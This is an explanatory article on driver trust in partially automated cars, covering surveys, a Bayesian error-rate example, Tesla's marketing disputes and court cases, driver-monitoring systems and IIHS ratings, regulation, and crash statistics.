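Simulator participants are often new to automation, while owners have had time to learn. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, surveyed drivers online in the winter of 2020–21 and kept 1,137 responses. Of the about 600 people who answered the questions on trust, 77% agreed that they could trust their partly automated car, and 70% would entrust a close relative's safety to it. They trusted some functions more than others, with 89% trusting the car to keep its speed and distance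 but only 72% trusting it to stay centred in the lane.

Although 88% of drivers said they monitored the car most of the time, more of them reported texting, making calls and eating with the automation on than when driving manually. Both answers could be honest, because someone who looks up between messages may feel that she is monitoring the car. But a Level 2 driver is supposed to watch all of the time, so monitoring most of the time is not enough.

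The sample probably had a higher proportion of enthusiasts than drivers in general, because Nordhoff and colleagues recruited at Tesla charging stations, in owners' clubs and car forums, and among Toyota's own employees. They also accepted people whose cars had adaptive cruise control and a lane departure warning, a combination that doesn't steer. For a second analysis of the same survey, *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?* (2023), Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues kept only the 628 regular users whose fairly new cars had both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

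The 2023 paper refers to the team's interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and FSD Beta, in which overtrust went along with looking away from the road, mind-wandering and driving while tired. Some users had tampered with the steering wheel to fool the car, and some had fallen asleep.

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched 99 of these interviews for remarks about particular manoeuvres. In 26 remarks, a user felt safe with the car's braking, though in seven of these the car had not braked as the user wanted. One driver kept a foot near the accelerator to override sudden braking, and said "That's how I feel very safe". This driver trusts his own ability to correct the car at least as much as he trusts the car. A questionnaire that asks only whether he feels safe will not distinguish him from an owner who thinks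 the car never makes mistakes.

### How much should a clean record raise trust?

A driver who encounters no errors has good reason to trust the car more. How much more depends on what she expected at the start and how far she has driven.

Statisticians can represent her first guess as a gamma distribution with shape *a* and exposure *b*. This gives the guess the same weight as having already seen *a* errors in *b* miles, so she expects *a*/*b* errors per mile. If she then sees *k* errors in *m* miles, her new expected rate is (*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *m*).

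Suppose she starts out expecting one critical error per 100 miles (*a* = 1, *b* = 100) and then drives 1,000 miles without one. Her expected rate falls to 1/(100 + 1,000), or one error per 1,100 miles.

| What she has experienced | Errors counted | Miles counted | Rate she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 100 | One per 100 miles |
| 1,000 miles without an error | 1 | 1,100 | One per 1,100 miles |
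| Then one error | 2 | 1,100 | One per 550 miles |
| Then 1,100 more miles without an error | 2 | 2,200 | One per 1,100 miles |

She can reasonably expect an error rate 11 times lower than she did at first. But the car is still far from the *human benchmark*, the crash rate of human drivers, which is one reported crash per 530,000 miles according to RAND's figures. At one critical error per 1,100 miles, the car would crash about 480 times as often as human drivers if nobody corrected its errors. The real gap would be smaller, because many minor crashes go unreported. Even so, at 900 miles a month, she would need about 49 years without an error before expecting a rate as low as the benchmark. On her current estimate, she has a 48% chance of at least one critical error in the next 1,000 miles.

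A driver's starting guess about the error rate matters too. A driver who first expected one error per 10,000 miles, and gave that guess as much weight as 10,000 miles of driving, should expect one per 11,000 after 1,000 miles without an error. That driver's trust should hardly change, because they already assumed the car was good.

Real drivers seem to settle on an opinion much sooner. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 first-time users of adaptive cruise control drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. That level of trust may have been accurate for that system on that route, but they could not have learned much about rare failures from five drives.

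The fixed route is itself a problem. Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure experience by the range of situations a driver has met, not by hours or miles. Suppose the driver in the example covered 900 of her 1,000 miles on motorways and 100 in town. If she started with the same guess for each and kept separate counts, she should now expect one error per 1,000 miles on motorways and one per 200 miles in town. If she uses the combined figure of one per 1,100 miles for both, she will trust the car far too much in town.

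Situations are harder to count than miles because, as Walker and colleagues concede, researchers don't agree on what a situation is from the driver's point of view, or when two are similar enough to count as one. A left turn in the rain may be the same situation as a left turn on a dry road, or it may need its own count because the car gets it wrong. A rough count of miles by type of road and weather would still be more useful to a driver than a single total.

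### Trust falls after a failure, then recovers

In the final drive of Ebinger and colleagues' study, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane, for about 20 seconds each time. The swerves came early in the drive for half the participants and late for the other half. Trust fell by about 31% on average after an early failure and 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant.

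Among the 20 people whose failures came early, trust started to rise within ten seconds of the end of the second swerve and fully recovered before the end of the roughly 15-minute drive. These people watched the road more after the failure, then went back to watching it about as much as before.

Ebinger and colleagues regard the quick adjustment as a sign of good temporal specificity. They also suggest helping drivers regain trust, since people lose the benefits of automation while they hesitate to use it. But the calculation above gives reason to think that trust recovered too fast. Drivers saw two failures in about 20 miles. Even a driver who started out expecting one failure per 1,100 miles should then expect about one per 370, and a few more miles without a failure would barely change that estimate.

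The participants may still have been answering sensibly. They were asked how much they trusted the system "at the moment", and the car was then driving well. If they thought a temporary fault had caused the swerves and then gone away, they had reason to relax. But the experimenters gave them no explanation, and a driver who doesn't know why a car swerved can't know that it won't do so again. The participants were also in a simulator, where a swerve can't hurt anyone, and they might have found a real one at motorway speed harder to forget.

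A failure doesn't always reduce trust. Ayoub and colleagues cite an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which the car made no requests to take over during people's first drive. When it made them in the second drive, people's trust did not fall. A long period without errors could have the same effect on an owner, who may dismiss the first serious error as a fluke.

### Instructions and on-screen warnings

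Telling people about a system's limits can help them start with a realistic opinion of it. The drivers in Beggiato and colleagues' study read the adaptive cruise control section of the manual before their first drive, but they forgot the limits they never encountered on the road. This is a problem for carmakers because drivers are least likely to encounter the rare failures that most need a warning, and so are most likely to forget them.

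Instructions can change behaviour even when they don't change trust. In the comparison of Levels 2 and 3, a few sentences of instruction were probably enough to make people hold the wheel. In the surprise tests on the track, however, some drivers watched the car hit an obstacle despite explicit instructions.

Another approach is to warn drivers when the system is uncertain. Ayoub and colleagues cite work by Okamura and colleagues, who gave simple cues to people who trusted an automated car too much. The cues helped them adjust their trust as the car's reliability changed. A good display could improve a driver's resolution by separating the difficult moments from the easy ones.

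Such a display works only if the system can detect when it is uncertain. A car can detect that fog has blinded a camera, but if it mistakes one object for another with high confidence, the display will show no uncertainty. Sometimes the driver can spot the mistake anyway. One FSD Beta user braked because he or she could see a train that the screen showed as a line of lorries.

### What Tesla called its systems

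An owner's trust starts to form before the first drive, and the product's name may be the first thing they learn about it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of advertising its driver assistance as something close to autonomy. The case concerned the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", which Tesla used in its marketing from May 2021, and a claim that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

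An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and concluded that the names were misleading and broke state law. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that Tesla followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department adopted the findings in December but reduced the penalty, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended.

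Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and the department announced in February that there would be no suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

Tesla also sued the department that month to overturn the decision. The company argued that it had repeatedly warned every buyer and user that the features "do not make the vehicle autonomous" (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*, 2026). The suit was apparently still undecided in late November 2026.

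Tesla is right that its customers saw warnings, but the warnings conflicted with the product's name. A buyer reads "Full Self-Driving" on the order page and "does not make the vehicle autonomous" below it, and after months of good drives, the name may seem more accurate. The department argued that Tesla's messages led to dangerous over-reliance. The judge's finding supports the claim that the messages were misleading, but it doesn't measure how much they changed anyone's driving.

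Customers have had less success in a separate case. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had allowed Californian buyers to sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The court said there was no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement on Tesla's website about the cars' hardware (Law360, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). That reasoning doesn't address whether the statement was true.

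### The Florida verdict

A Miami jury had to consider Autopilot's part in a fatal crash. In April 2019, George McGee drove his Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. The crash killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend, Insurance Journal reported.

In August 2025 the jury set compensatory damages at $129 million and ordered Tesla to pay one third, or $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to $243 million. Tesla said a pretrial agreement would cut this to $172 million even if it lost its appeal, but the plaintiffs disputed its reading of the agreement (Michigan Public, 2025).

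The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla took the case to a federal appeals court. In July, Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla's defects contributed to the crash and that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Most recently, in November, Tesla argued that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not any defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

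McGee could have been both reckless and misled. A driver who thinks the car will stop by itself has less reason to leave a dropped phone on the floor, though McGee, like Kyle Shanahan, might have reached for it anyway. The verdict shows that a jury can hold a carmaker partly responsible for a crash even when the driver wasn't looking at the road. It concerns a car and software from 2019, so it isn't evidence about how reliable FSD is today.

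### Advertising to older drivers

Tesla has continued to promote FSD to people who may find it hard to supervise. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, describes a video Tesla posted in July 2026 of a 93-year-old woman in San Diego who uses the system to visit her family and run errands. In March, Tesla had shared a video of an 87-year-old trying it in a Cybertruck pickup, with the message that FSD "can give you back your freedom". Tesla cautions on its own support page that none of the system's features can replace an attentive driver.

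Brian White, a car-crash lawyer, told Osmonbekov that the older people who would benefit most from a self-driving car are often the least able to supervise one. Lawyers like him may profit from suing Tesla, but his reasoning is sound. It applies to Carolyn McBride, the 72-year-old owner who has trouble seeing at night.

Some people in their eighties see and react well, so age alone isn't enough to judge a driver. But an older driver and the car may both have trouble at traffic signals. University of Iowa researchers found that drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals. When federal regulators opened their investigation of FSD in 2025, they had six reports of crashes in which a Tesla using it had run a red light.

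## How do cars monitor their drivers, and does it keep them attentive?

A warning on an order page does little to keep drivers attentive after months of good drives, so a Level 2 car needs to check on its driver during the trip. *Driver monitoring* uses sensors to track the driver's hands, head or eyes, along with warnings and consequences for drivers who ignore them.

### Sensors in the steering wheel

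The simplest sensor measures torque, the twisting force of the driver's hands on the wheel. If it registers no force for a while, the car asks the driver to hold the wheel. However, a relaxed hand may not push hard enough to register. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. Of the mildest alerts for which video showed the driver's hands, 52% came when at least one hand was already on the wheel.

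A touch-sensitive wheel senses the small electrical change a hand causes, even if the hand is still. It should therefore raise fewer false alarms. But a driver can keep a hand on the wheel while reading a message, so neither kind of sensor can detect whether the driver is watching the road.

### Cameras that follow the face

Many newer cars point a camera at the driver's face and use infrared light so that it works in the dark without dazzling anyone. Software can estimate *head pose*, the direction the face is pointing, from features such as the nose and eyes. *Gaze* is the direction the eyes are pointing, and *eyelid closure* is how far and how long the lids are shut.

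Head pose is the easiest of these to measure, but it misses a driver who glances down at a phone without moving their head. *User Evaluation of Passenger Assistance System Concepts on Public Highways* describes an early Toyota system that sounded a warning if it detected an obstacle while the driver's head was turned away, and braked if the driver didn't react.

Software can track a driver's eyes by looking for infrared light reflecting off the pupils. The system in *Improving Night Time Driving Safety Using Vision-Based Classification Techniques* warns the driver when it can't find both pupils for longer than a set number of video frames. This detects closed eyes, but anything else that hides the pupils could also trigger the warning.

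Signs of drowsiness include frequent blinking, long eye closures, yawning and nodding, according to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021). A single blink is almost no evidence of drowsiness, so the software has to look for a pattern over time. A longer period provides more evidence but delays the warning.

### How glances become a warning

Drivers have to check their mirrors and speedometer, so a monitor can't treat every glance away from the windscreen as a lapse. In *Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms*, Kircher, Ahlstrom and Kircher describe AttenD, an algorithm developed in Sweden that gives the driver a two-second allowance called a buffer.

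AttenD's buffer drains while the driver looks away from the view through the windows, and refills when they look back. Refilling starts after a delay of 0.1 seconds, because the driver's eyes and mind need a moment to readjust to the road. The first second of a glance at a mirror or the speedometer does not drain the buffer. When the buffer reaches zero, AttenD classes the driver as distracted and warns them, unless the car is travelling at 50 km/h or less or the driver is indicating, braking or steering sharply.

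In the example below, a driver on a motorway starts with a full buffer and looks back and forth between a phone and the road. The example assumes that the buffer refills as fast as it drains.

| Where the driver looks | For how long | Change in buffer | Buffer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 1.0 s | −1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.5 s | +0.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Phone | 1.0 s | −1.0 s | 0.4 s |
| Road | 0.5 s | +0.4 s | 0.8 s |
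| Phone | 0.8 s | −0.8 s | 0 s (warning) |

The warning comes after 3.8 seconds, although no glance at the phone lasted more than one second. A rule that counted only single glances of two seconds or more would not have triggered a warning. By contrast, a 1.5-second look at a mirror would have reduced a full buffer by only half a second.

AttenD also tolerates a lot of distraction. Under the same assumption, looking at the road for 1.1 seconds restores what a one-second glance at the phone used up. A driver who alternated this way would look at the phone almost half the time and never receive a warning.

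Kircher and colleagues tested AttenD with seven people who drove a specially equipped Saab. For about ten days the system recorded distraction silently, and for the next three weeks it warned drivers by vibrating the seat. It detected distraction an average of 564 times per driver, or about once every 8 km. Drivers did not look back at the road any faster or more fully after a vibration than they had after the silent detections.

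Seven drivers are too few to establish that such warnings don't work, and their results varied widely. Kircher and colleagues suggest that a vibrating seat may have been the wrong signal. They also point out that averages could hide a drop in the longest and most dangerous glances.

*Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (2021) describes a later version, AttenD2.0, which has separate buffers for the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments. These can change at different rates depending on the road. Near a slip road, for example, the driver needs to check the sides and mirrors. Someone who stares straight ahead there would empty the mirror buffer, and the software would class them as inattentive even though their eyes never left the road.

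### From a warning to a stop

Warnings usually start gently to avoid annoying or startling the driver. They then add sound or vibration, because a driver who isn't looking at the screen won't see a message on it.

Mueller and colleagues studied cars running Tesla software from 2021 and 2022. In these cars, Autopilot first showed a small icon of grey hands on a wheel, a written request and a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing for up to 15 seconds, the hands turned red and a tone sounded. Two tones followed. In the last stage, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and blocked automated steering for the rest of the drive (a *lockout*). The software could skip stages, and in three cases went straight from the first to the last.

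Most cars keep steering during the slowdown, because the driver may be asleep or ill. But a car that stops in a traffic lane is a hazard, so some cars also call for help. A lockout can't start until the driver has taken over, or nobody would be steering.

### The IIHS safeguard ratings

IIHS began rating these safeguards in March 2024. Its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) sets deadlines that run from the moment the driver stops paying attention. For a good rating in attention reminders, a system must warn the driver in two ways, such as sound and a visual message, within 10 seconds. Within 20 seconds, it must add a third kind of alert or begin slowing the car. The limits for an acceptable rating are 15 and 30 seconds.

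A good rating for driver monitoring requires the car to track the driver's eyes, head and hands, and to detect when something covers the camera or the driver's face. For a good rating in emergency procedures, the car must begin slowing within 35 seconds, call for help, and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

Other categories cover the driver's involvement. Automated lane changes should require the driver's consent, and the car shouldn't move off by itself after a long stop or while the driver is looking elsewhere. Lane centering should stay on when the driver makes a small steering correction. The system should not work if the driver is unbelted or has switched off automatic emergency braking or the lane departure features.

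IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated one of the first 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. In one test, Lexus Teammate, the acceptable system, gave audible and visual alerts after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. Seven systems failed to give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds.

The overall rating is good for up to 9 demerits, acceptable for 10 to 29, marginal for 30 to 49 and poor for anything higher. The totals below apply the published weights to the grades IIHS lists. They include the three categories on driver involvement, which the table leaves out.

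| System | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Safety features | Total demerits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good | 21 |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal | Acceptable | 45 |
| GM Super Cruise | Poor | Good | Good | Good | 46 |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | Poor | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | 50 |
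| Ford BlueCruise | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor | 73 |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Poor | 110 |

A poor grade for safety features adds 50 demerits, which is enough for a poor rating overall. Eight of the 14 systems got that grade. BlueCruise got only 23 demerits in the other categories, so it would have been rated acceptable if it had required seat belts and the other protections. Its poor rating is therefore weak evidence that it lets drivers look away. FSD got 60 demerits in the other categories, so it would still have been rated poor.

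No system earned a good grade for driver monitoring, and eight were rated poor. Ford disagreed with the findings, and BMW said its own tests had found no clear advantage to turning on the monitoring camera in a system that requires hands on the wheel (Fortune, 2024).

IIHS tested in daylight and dry weather, on flat, straight roads, and the driver could not wear sunglasses in the eye-tracking tests. A car that performs well under those conditions might still fail to track its driver at night or in low sun. However, each test usually had three runs and only the worst counted, so one lucky run was not enough to pass.

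IIHS expected rapid improvement, but its ratings still cover only the original 14 systems. The Tesla software it rated dates from 2023, so buyers can't use the ratings to judge how well FSD monitors its driver today.

### What drivers learn from reminders

Mueller and colleagues recorded 3,858 alerts over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, or about one every three miles. Nearly all of them ended at the first stage. Drivers were learning to respond before the warnings became unpleasant. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first-stage alerts rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%.

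The drivers did not become more attentive. In the seconds around first-stage alerts, the share of time they had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month, and the share they spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by nine. By the fourth week, they took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that people trained to think paying attention means nudging the wheel will do exactly that.

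The reminders may still have helped, since several short lapses are probably safer than one long one. But every driver had the same reminders, so the study can't show how inattentive drivers would have become without them. It was also small, and the cars checked only steering torque. A quick nudge of the wheel would be less likely to stop the reminders if a camera tracked the driver's eyes.

Lockouts, the strongest consequence, affected only four of the 14 drivers, and one of them had 12 of the 16 lockouts. That driver tried to switch Autopilot back on after three of those lockouts, once within two seconds. Weekly lockouts fell from nine to one over the month, so even this driver may have learned from the penalty. However, in eight of the nine lockouts where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was on the wheel when the warnings began. Those drivers ignored several alerts,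 but the torque sensor had also failed to detect their hands.

Lockouts may be common among regular users. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports that about 40% of surveyed Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had at some point switched off and would not turn back on. Some had confused a temporary suspension with a lockout, so the true figure is lower.

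*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 people who each drove a Volvo with its Pilot Assist system for four weeks. They were more likely to use a phone, eat or do something else with their hands and eyes when Pilot Assist was on than when they drove manually. During the study, Volvo updated the system to improve its reminders, adding a picture of hands on a wheel, a change from amber to red and more urgent tones. The nine people who drove after the update were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist.

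This doesn't show that better reminders made things worse, because Reagan and colleagues had also made two other changes that could each have led to more distraction. They had changed their recruitment to find people who drove more on highways, and the training for this last group emphasised the benefits of the automation instead of its limits. The result still suggests that clearer icons and louder tones are not enough if the car checks only the hands.

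Some drivers also deliberately defeat monitoring systems, so a car that issues no warnings may not have an attentive driver.

### Letting the driver steer too

Another approach is to give drivers something to do. With *cooperative steering*, a driver can nudge the car to one side of the lane without switching the automation off. When IIHS surveyed 1,260 owners, Ford's and Nissan's systems allowed this, while Tesla's and GM's stopped centering the car if the driver steered.

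In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), the owners watched videos of a car overtaking a pickup with a trailer. Owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel when the trailer stayed close to the lane line, and 48% less likely when it weaved in and out of its lane.

Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, thinks drivers may hesitate to steer if they then have to keep switching the system back on. This is plausible, and designers could act on it without adding sensors. But the owners were describing what they would do, and Ford and Nissan buyers may differ from Tesla and GM buyers in other ways. The difference does not seem to come from knowing how the car works, because most owners in both groups thought their system was cooperative.

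### What a camera can't see

Mueller and colleagues note that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. A camera can detect whether a driver is facing the road with open eyes. Many of the drivers who hit an obstacle in the test-track experiments would have passed that check, because they were looking straight at the obstacle.

Drivers absorbed in thought tend to stare at the centre of the road instead of scanning. Kircher and colleagues describe an algorithm by Trent Victor that measured how much of a driver's gaze fell near the road centre over a minute. It gave a visual distraction warning if the share was below 58% and classified the driver as lost in thought if it was above 92%. But undistracted drivers in a separate simulator study averaged over 90%, so the upper limit could easily flag someone who was driving normally on a dull road.

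Researchers also lack an agreed definition of attention to test their algorithms against. *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* proposes that drivers are attentive if they have checked every relevant area in time, whether or not anything was there. At a junction, this would include looking down the crossing road for traffic. To apply this definition, a car would need data on the traffic rules, the layout of the junction and the driver's intended route. Even then, it could detect only where the driver had looked, and a driver can glance at a cyclist without noticing them.

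### What regulators require

IIHS can only grade carmakers, but regulators can require changes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after NHTSA found that Autopilot's safeguards might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts and additional checks on the driver. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because some cars had crashed after receiving it. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it. The drivers in Mueller's study used software from before the recall, so the study can't show whether the update changed how drivers behave.

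In Europe, UN Regulation 171 has covered Level 2 systems since September 2024. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and, if not, to give increasingly urgent warnings. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must stop itself. The United States doesn't apply UN vehicle regulations.

Tesla also sought exemptions for parts of FSD that the regulation did not yet allow. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law lets one member state provisionally approve a technology that existing rules don't cover, and other countries can then choose whether to accept that approval. This helps explain why Dutch owners could use FSD from April 2026 while French owners were still waiting in October. Nordic officials had good reason to ask about hands-free driving on icy roads, because even a driver who is watching the road needs time to take hold of the wheel when the car begins to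 slide.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, gives more credit under its 2026 rules to systems that continuously track the driver's eyes and head. Carmakers don't have to meet these rules, but they like to advertise five-star ratings. In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft of a mandatory national standard that would require cars with Level 2 systems to monitor the driver's hands and gaze.

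### Fewer alarms, or less monitoring?

Carmakers also face pressure to relax monitoring. Drivers dislike frequent alerts, and a system that lets them look at a phone is easier to sell. In 2025, Elon Musk told shareholders that Tesla was almost comfortable with people texting while FSD drove, which would mean the car no longer alerted drivers when they showed one of the clearest signs of distraction.

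Better software could justify this only if it made up for the driver's lost attention. In July, David Harkey told WTOP News (*New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out*, 2026) that partial automation can improve safety, but that he worries it will enable more distraction. In 2024, his institute found little evidence that it prevents crashes.

Reducing false alarms is a better reason to change the monitoring. Software that checks a driver every ten seconds makes 360 checks an hour. If the driver is dangerously distracted at four of those checks, and the software detects all four but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 356, it will produce about 3.6 false alarms an hour. Nearly half of its warnings will be wrong, even though 99% of its checks are correct. People who receive that many false alarms may stop taking the real ones seriously.

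Monitoring systems can reduce false alarms by taking traffic into account. *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (2024) combines AttenD with an estimate of how risky the scene is, so that the system warns drivers only when they appear inattentive and the scene appears risky. A glance at the radio would then trigger a warning behind a braking lorry but not on an empty road.

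Warning only when the estimated risk is high suits a driver who is steering and needs help noticing hazards. It is riskier in a Level 2 car, where the driver has to catch what the automation misses. If the car's sensors fail to detect a stationary lorry, the risk estimate stays low and the driver gets no warning. A Level 2 car therefore needs to warn an inattentive driver even when it detects nothing wrong on the road, and some of those warnings will seem unnecessary.

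## Do cars with partial automation crash less?

A driver who often looks at a phone may still crash less with a Level 2 system than without one, if the software makes up for the lost attention. Experiments on attention can't show whether it does, but crash records might, because they reflect how the car and driver perform together on real roads.

Studies of older systems for motorway driving have found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Tesla reports far fewer crashes with FSD, but its figures don't separate the effect of the software from the effects of newer cars, easier roads and drivers who switch the system off when driving gets hard.

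### An early result in Nissan's favour

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, compares insurance claims for cars with and without a given feature. HLDI's *Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (2019) covers the 2017–18 Nissan Rogue, an SUV. Some Rogues had ProPILOT Assist, a basic Level 2 system. The analysts used a regression to separate its effect from the effects of automatic emergency braking, other features, and differences in drivers' age, sex, marital status and location.

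Cars with ProPILOT had 12% fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 28% to 43% fewer injury claims, depending on the type of cover. HLDI took this as early evidence that the system was preventing crashes, but warned that it might be too early to credit lane centering.

The evidence was weak. ProPILOT cars accounted for only 2% of the insured time in the study, about 9,000 of 462,000 car-years. Only one of the five types of claim had a statistically significant reduction. Even if ProPILOT had no effect and the five results were independent, there would be a 23% chance of at least one significant result.

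In an earlier HLDI study, collision claims for the Tesla Model S fell by 13% after software updates added Autopilot. The updates also added other features, such as side-collision avoidance, that could have caused the drop.

### Why the verdict changed

When HLDI looked again in 2021, with another model year of Rogues, the extra benefit disappeared. IIHS (2024) reported that Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer property damage claims, but that adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT brought no further reduction. Among 2013–17 BMWs and Minis, claims were 13% lower with warning and emergency braking, and 25% lower when the cars also had adaptive cruise control. Adding BMW's partial automation brought no statistically significant further reduction.

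These insurance records don't include the type of road or whether the system was on. A system that prevents motorway crashes could therefore have little visible effect on the total, which includes many low-speed collisions.

In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) looked for a benefit that a count of all crashes could hide. She used police-reported crashes from 17 states and counted only the types that partial automation might prevent. She also separated motorways, where drivers are most likely to use the system, from roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where the system should make little difference.

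| Crash type | Rogues with ProPILOT compared with | Difference on motorways | Difference on slow roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | Rogues with emergency braking alone | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Lane departure | Rogues with lane departure prevention alone | 25% lower | 31% lower |

Cars with ProPILOT had fewer crashes on motorways, but they also had 43% fewer rear-end crashes on slow roads, where the system can't plausibly have prevented that many. Below 37 mph, its lane centering works only behind another vehicle, and few people would use it on a residential street. Something else about these cars or their owners must explain much of the difference on slow roads, and it probably affected the motorway results too.

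Better headlights may explain part of the difference. Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have them, and the difference in lane departure crashes on motorways grew to 43% in the dark. For BMWs, Cicchino found no significant reduction in lane departure crashes on either kind of road.

Her study can't establish whether ProPILOT had a good effect, a bad effect or none, because the other differences between the cars were large enough to hide it. If those differences cut rear-end crashes by 43% on motorways as well, ProPILOT would have to increase those crashes by 30% to leave the 26% reduction in the table. That 30% figure isn't credible, because headlights and driving habits may matter more on some roads than on others.

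### What these studies can say about cars in 2026

The newest cars in Cicchino's study are now about seven years old. ProPILOT followed lanes and checked for hands on the wheel, while FSD drives through cities and uses a camera to monitor the driver. FSD might prevent more crashes than ProPILOT did because it works on the streets where crashes are most frequent, but it might also cause more because drivers have more opportunities to stop watching the road.

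Some evidence about newer motorway systems is favourable. LeBlanc and colleagues reported in 2023 that Cadillac drivers were less likely to brake hard with Super Cruise on than when driving manually in similar conditions. Hard braking is often a sign of a near miss, but less of it doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman cites GM's claim of no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles.

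Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicles, notes that at-fault crashes are not the same as all crashes. By Tesla's figures, manually driven Teslas would have about 150 crashes serious enough to deploy an airbag over that distance on motorways. Either Super Cruise is extraordinarily safe, or counting only at-fault crashes leaves out many others. GM has described Super Cruise as an enhancement to driving and not a safety feature, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024).

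Ordinary crash avoidance features have also improved. HLDI found that bundles of these features on Mazdas cut insurance claims by up to 39%, according to CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026). IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* attributes much of the added benefit to emergency braking that also works for pedestrians or in reverse. A new car with partial automation may therefore crash much less than an old car even if nobody switches the automation on.

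### The claim that FSD is seven times safer

Tesla has long compared its cars' crash rate with the American average. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash per 7.08 million miles on Autopilot, against one per 670,000 miles nationally, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts*. Tesla executives repeated the "10x safer" claim through much of 2025.

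In November 2025 Tesla removed Autopilot miles from the comparison, because they came mostly from motorways, and began to claim that FSD has seven times fewer major collisions, which it was still claiming in May 2026. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives February figures of 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in North America, or one per 5.3 million miles.

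Tesla counts a collision as major if it fires an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. The national figure counts crashes after which a vehicle was towed away, and many of those are too mild to fire an airbag. This makes human drivers seem to crash more often than they would under Tesla's definition. When Marco Benedetti, the former federal statistician, compared only airbag crashes for Reuters, the tenfold advantage shrank to about threefold, Carrier Management reported. If the sevenfold claim shrank in the same proportion, the advantage would be a little over twofold.

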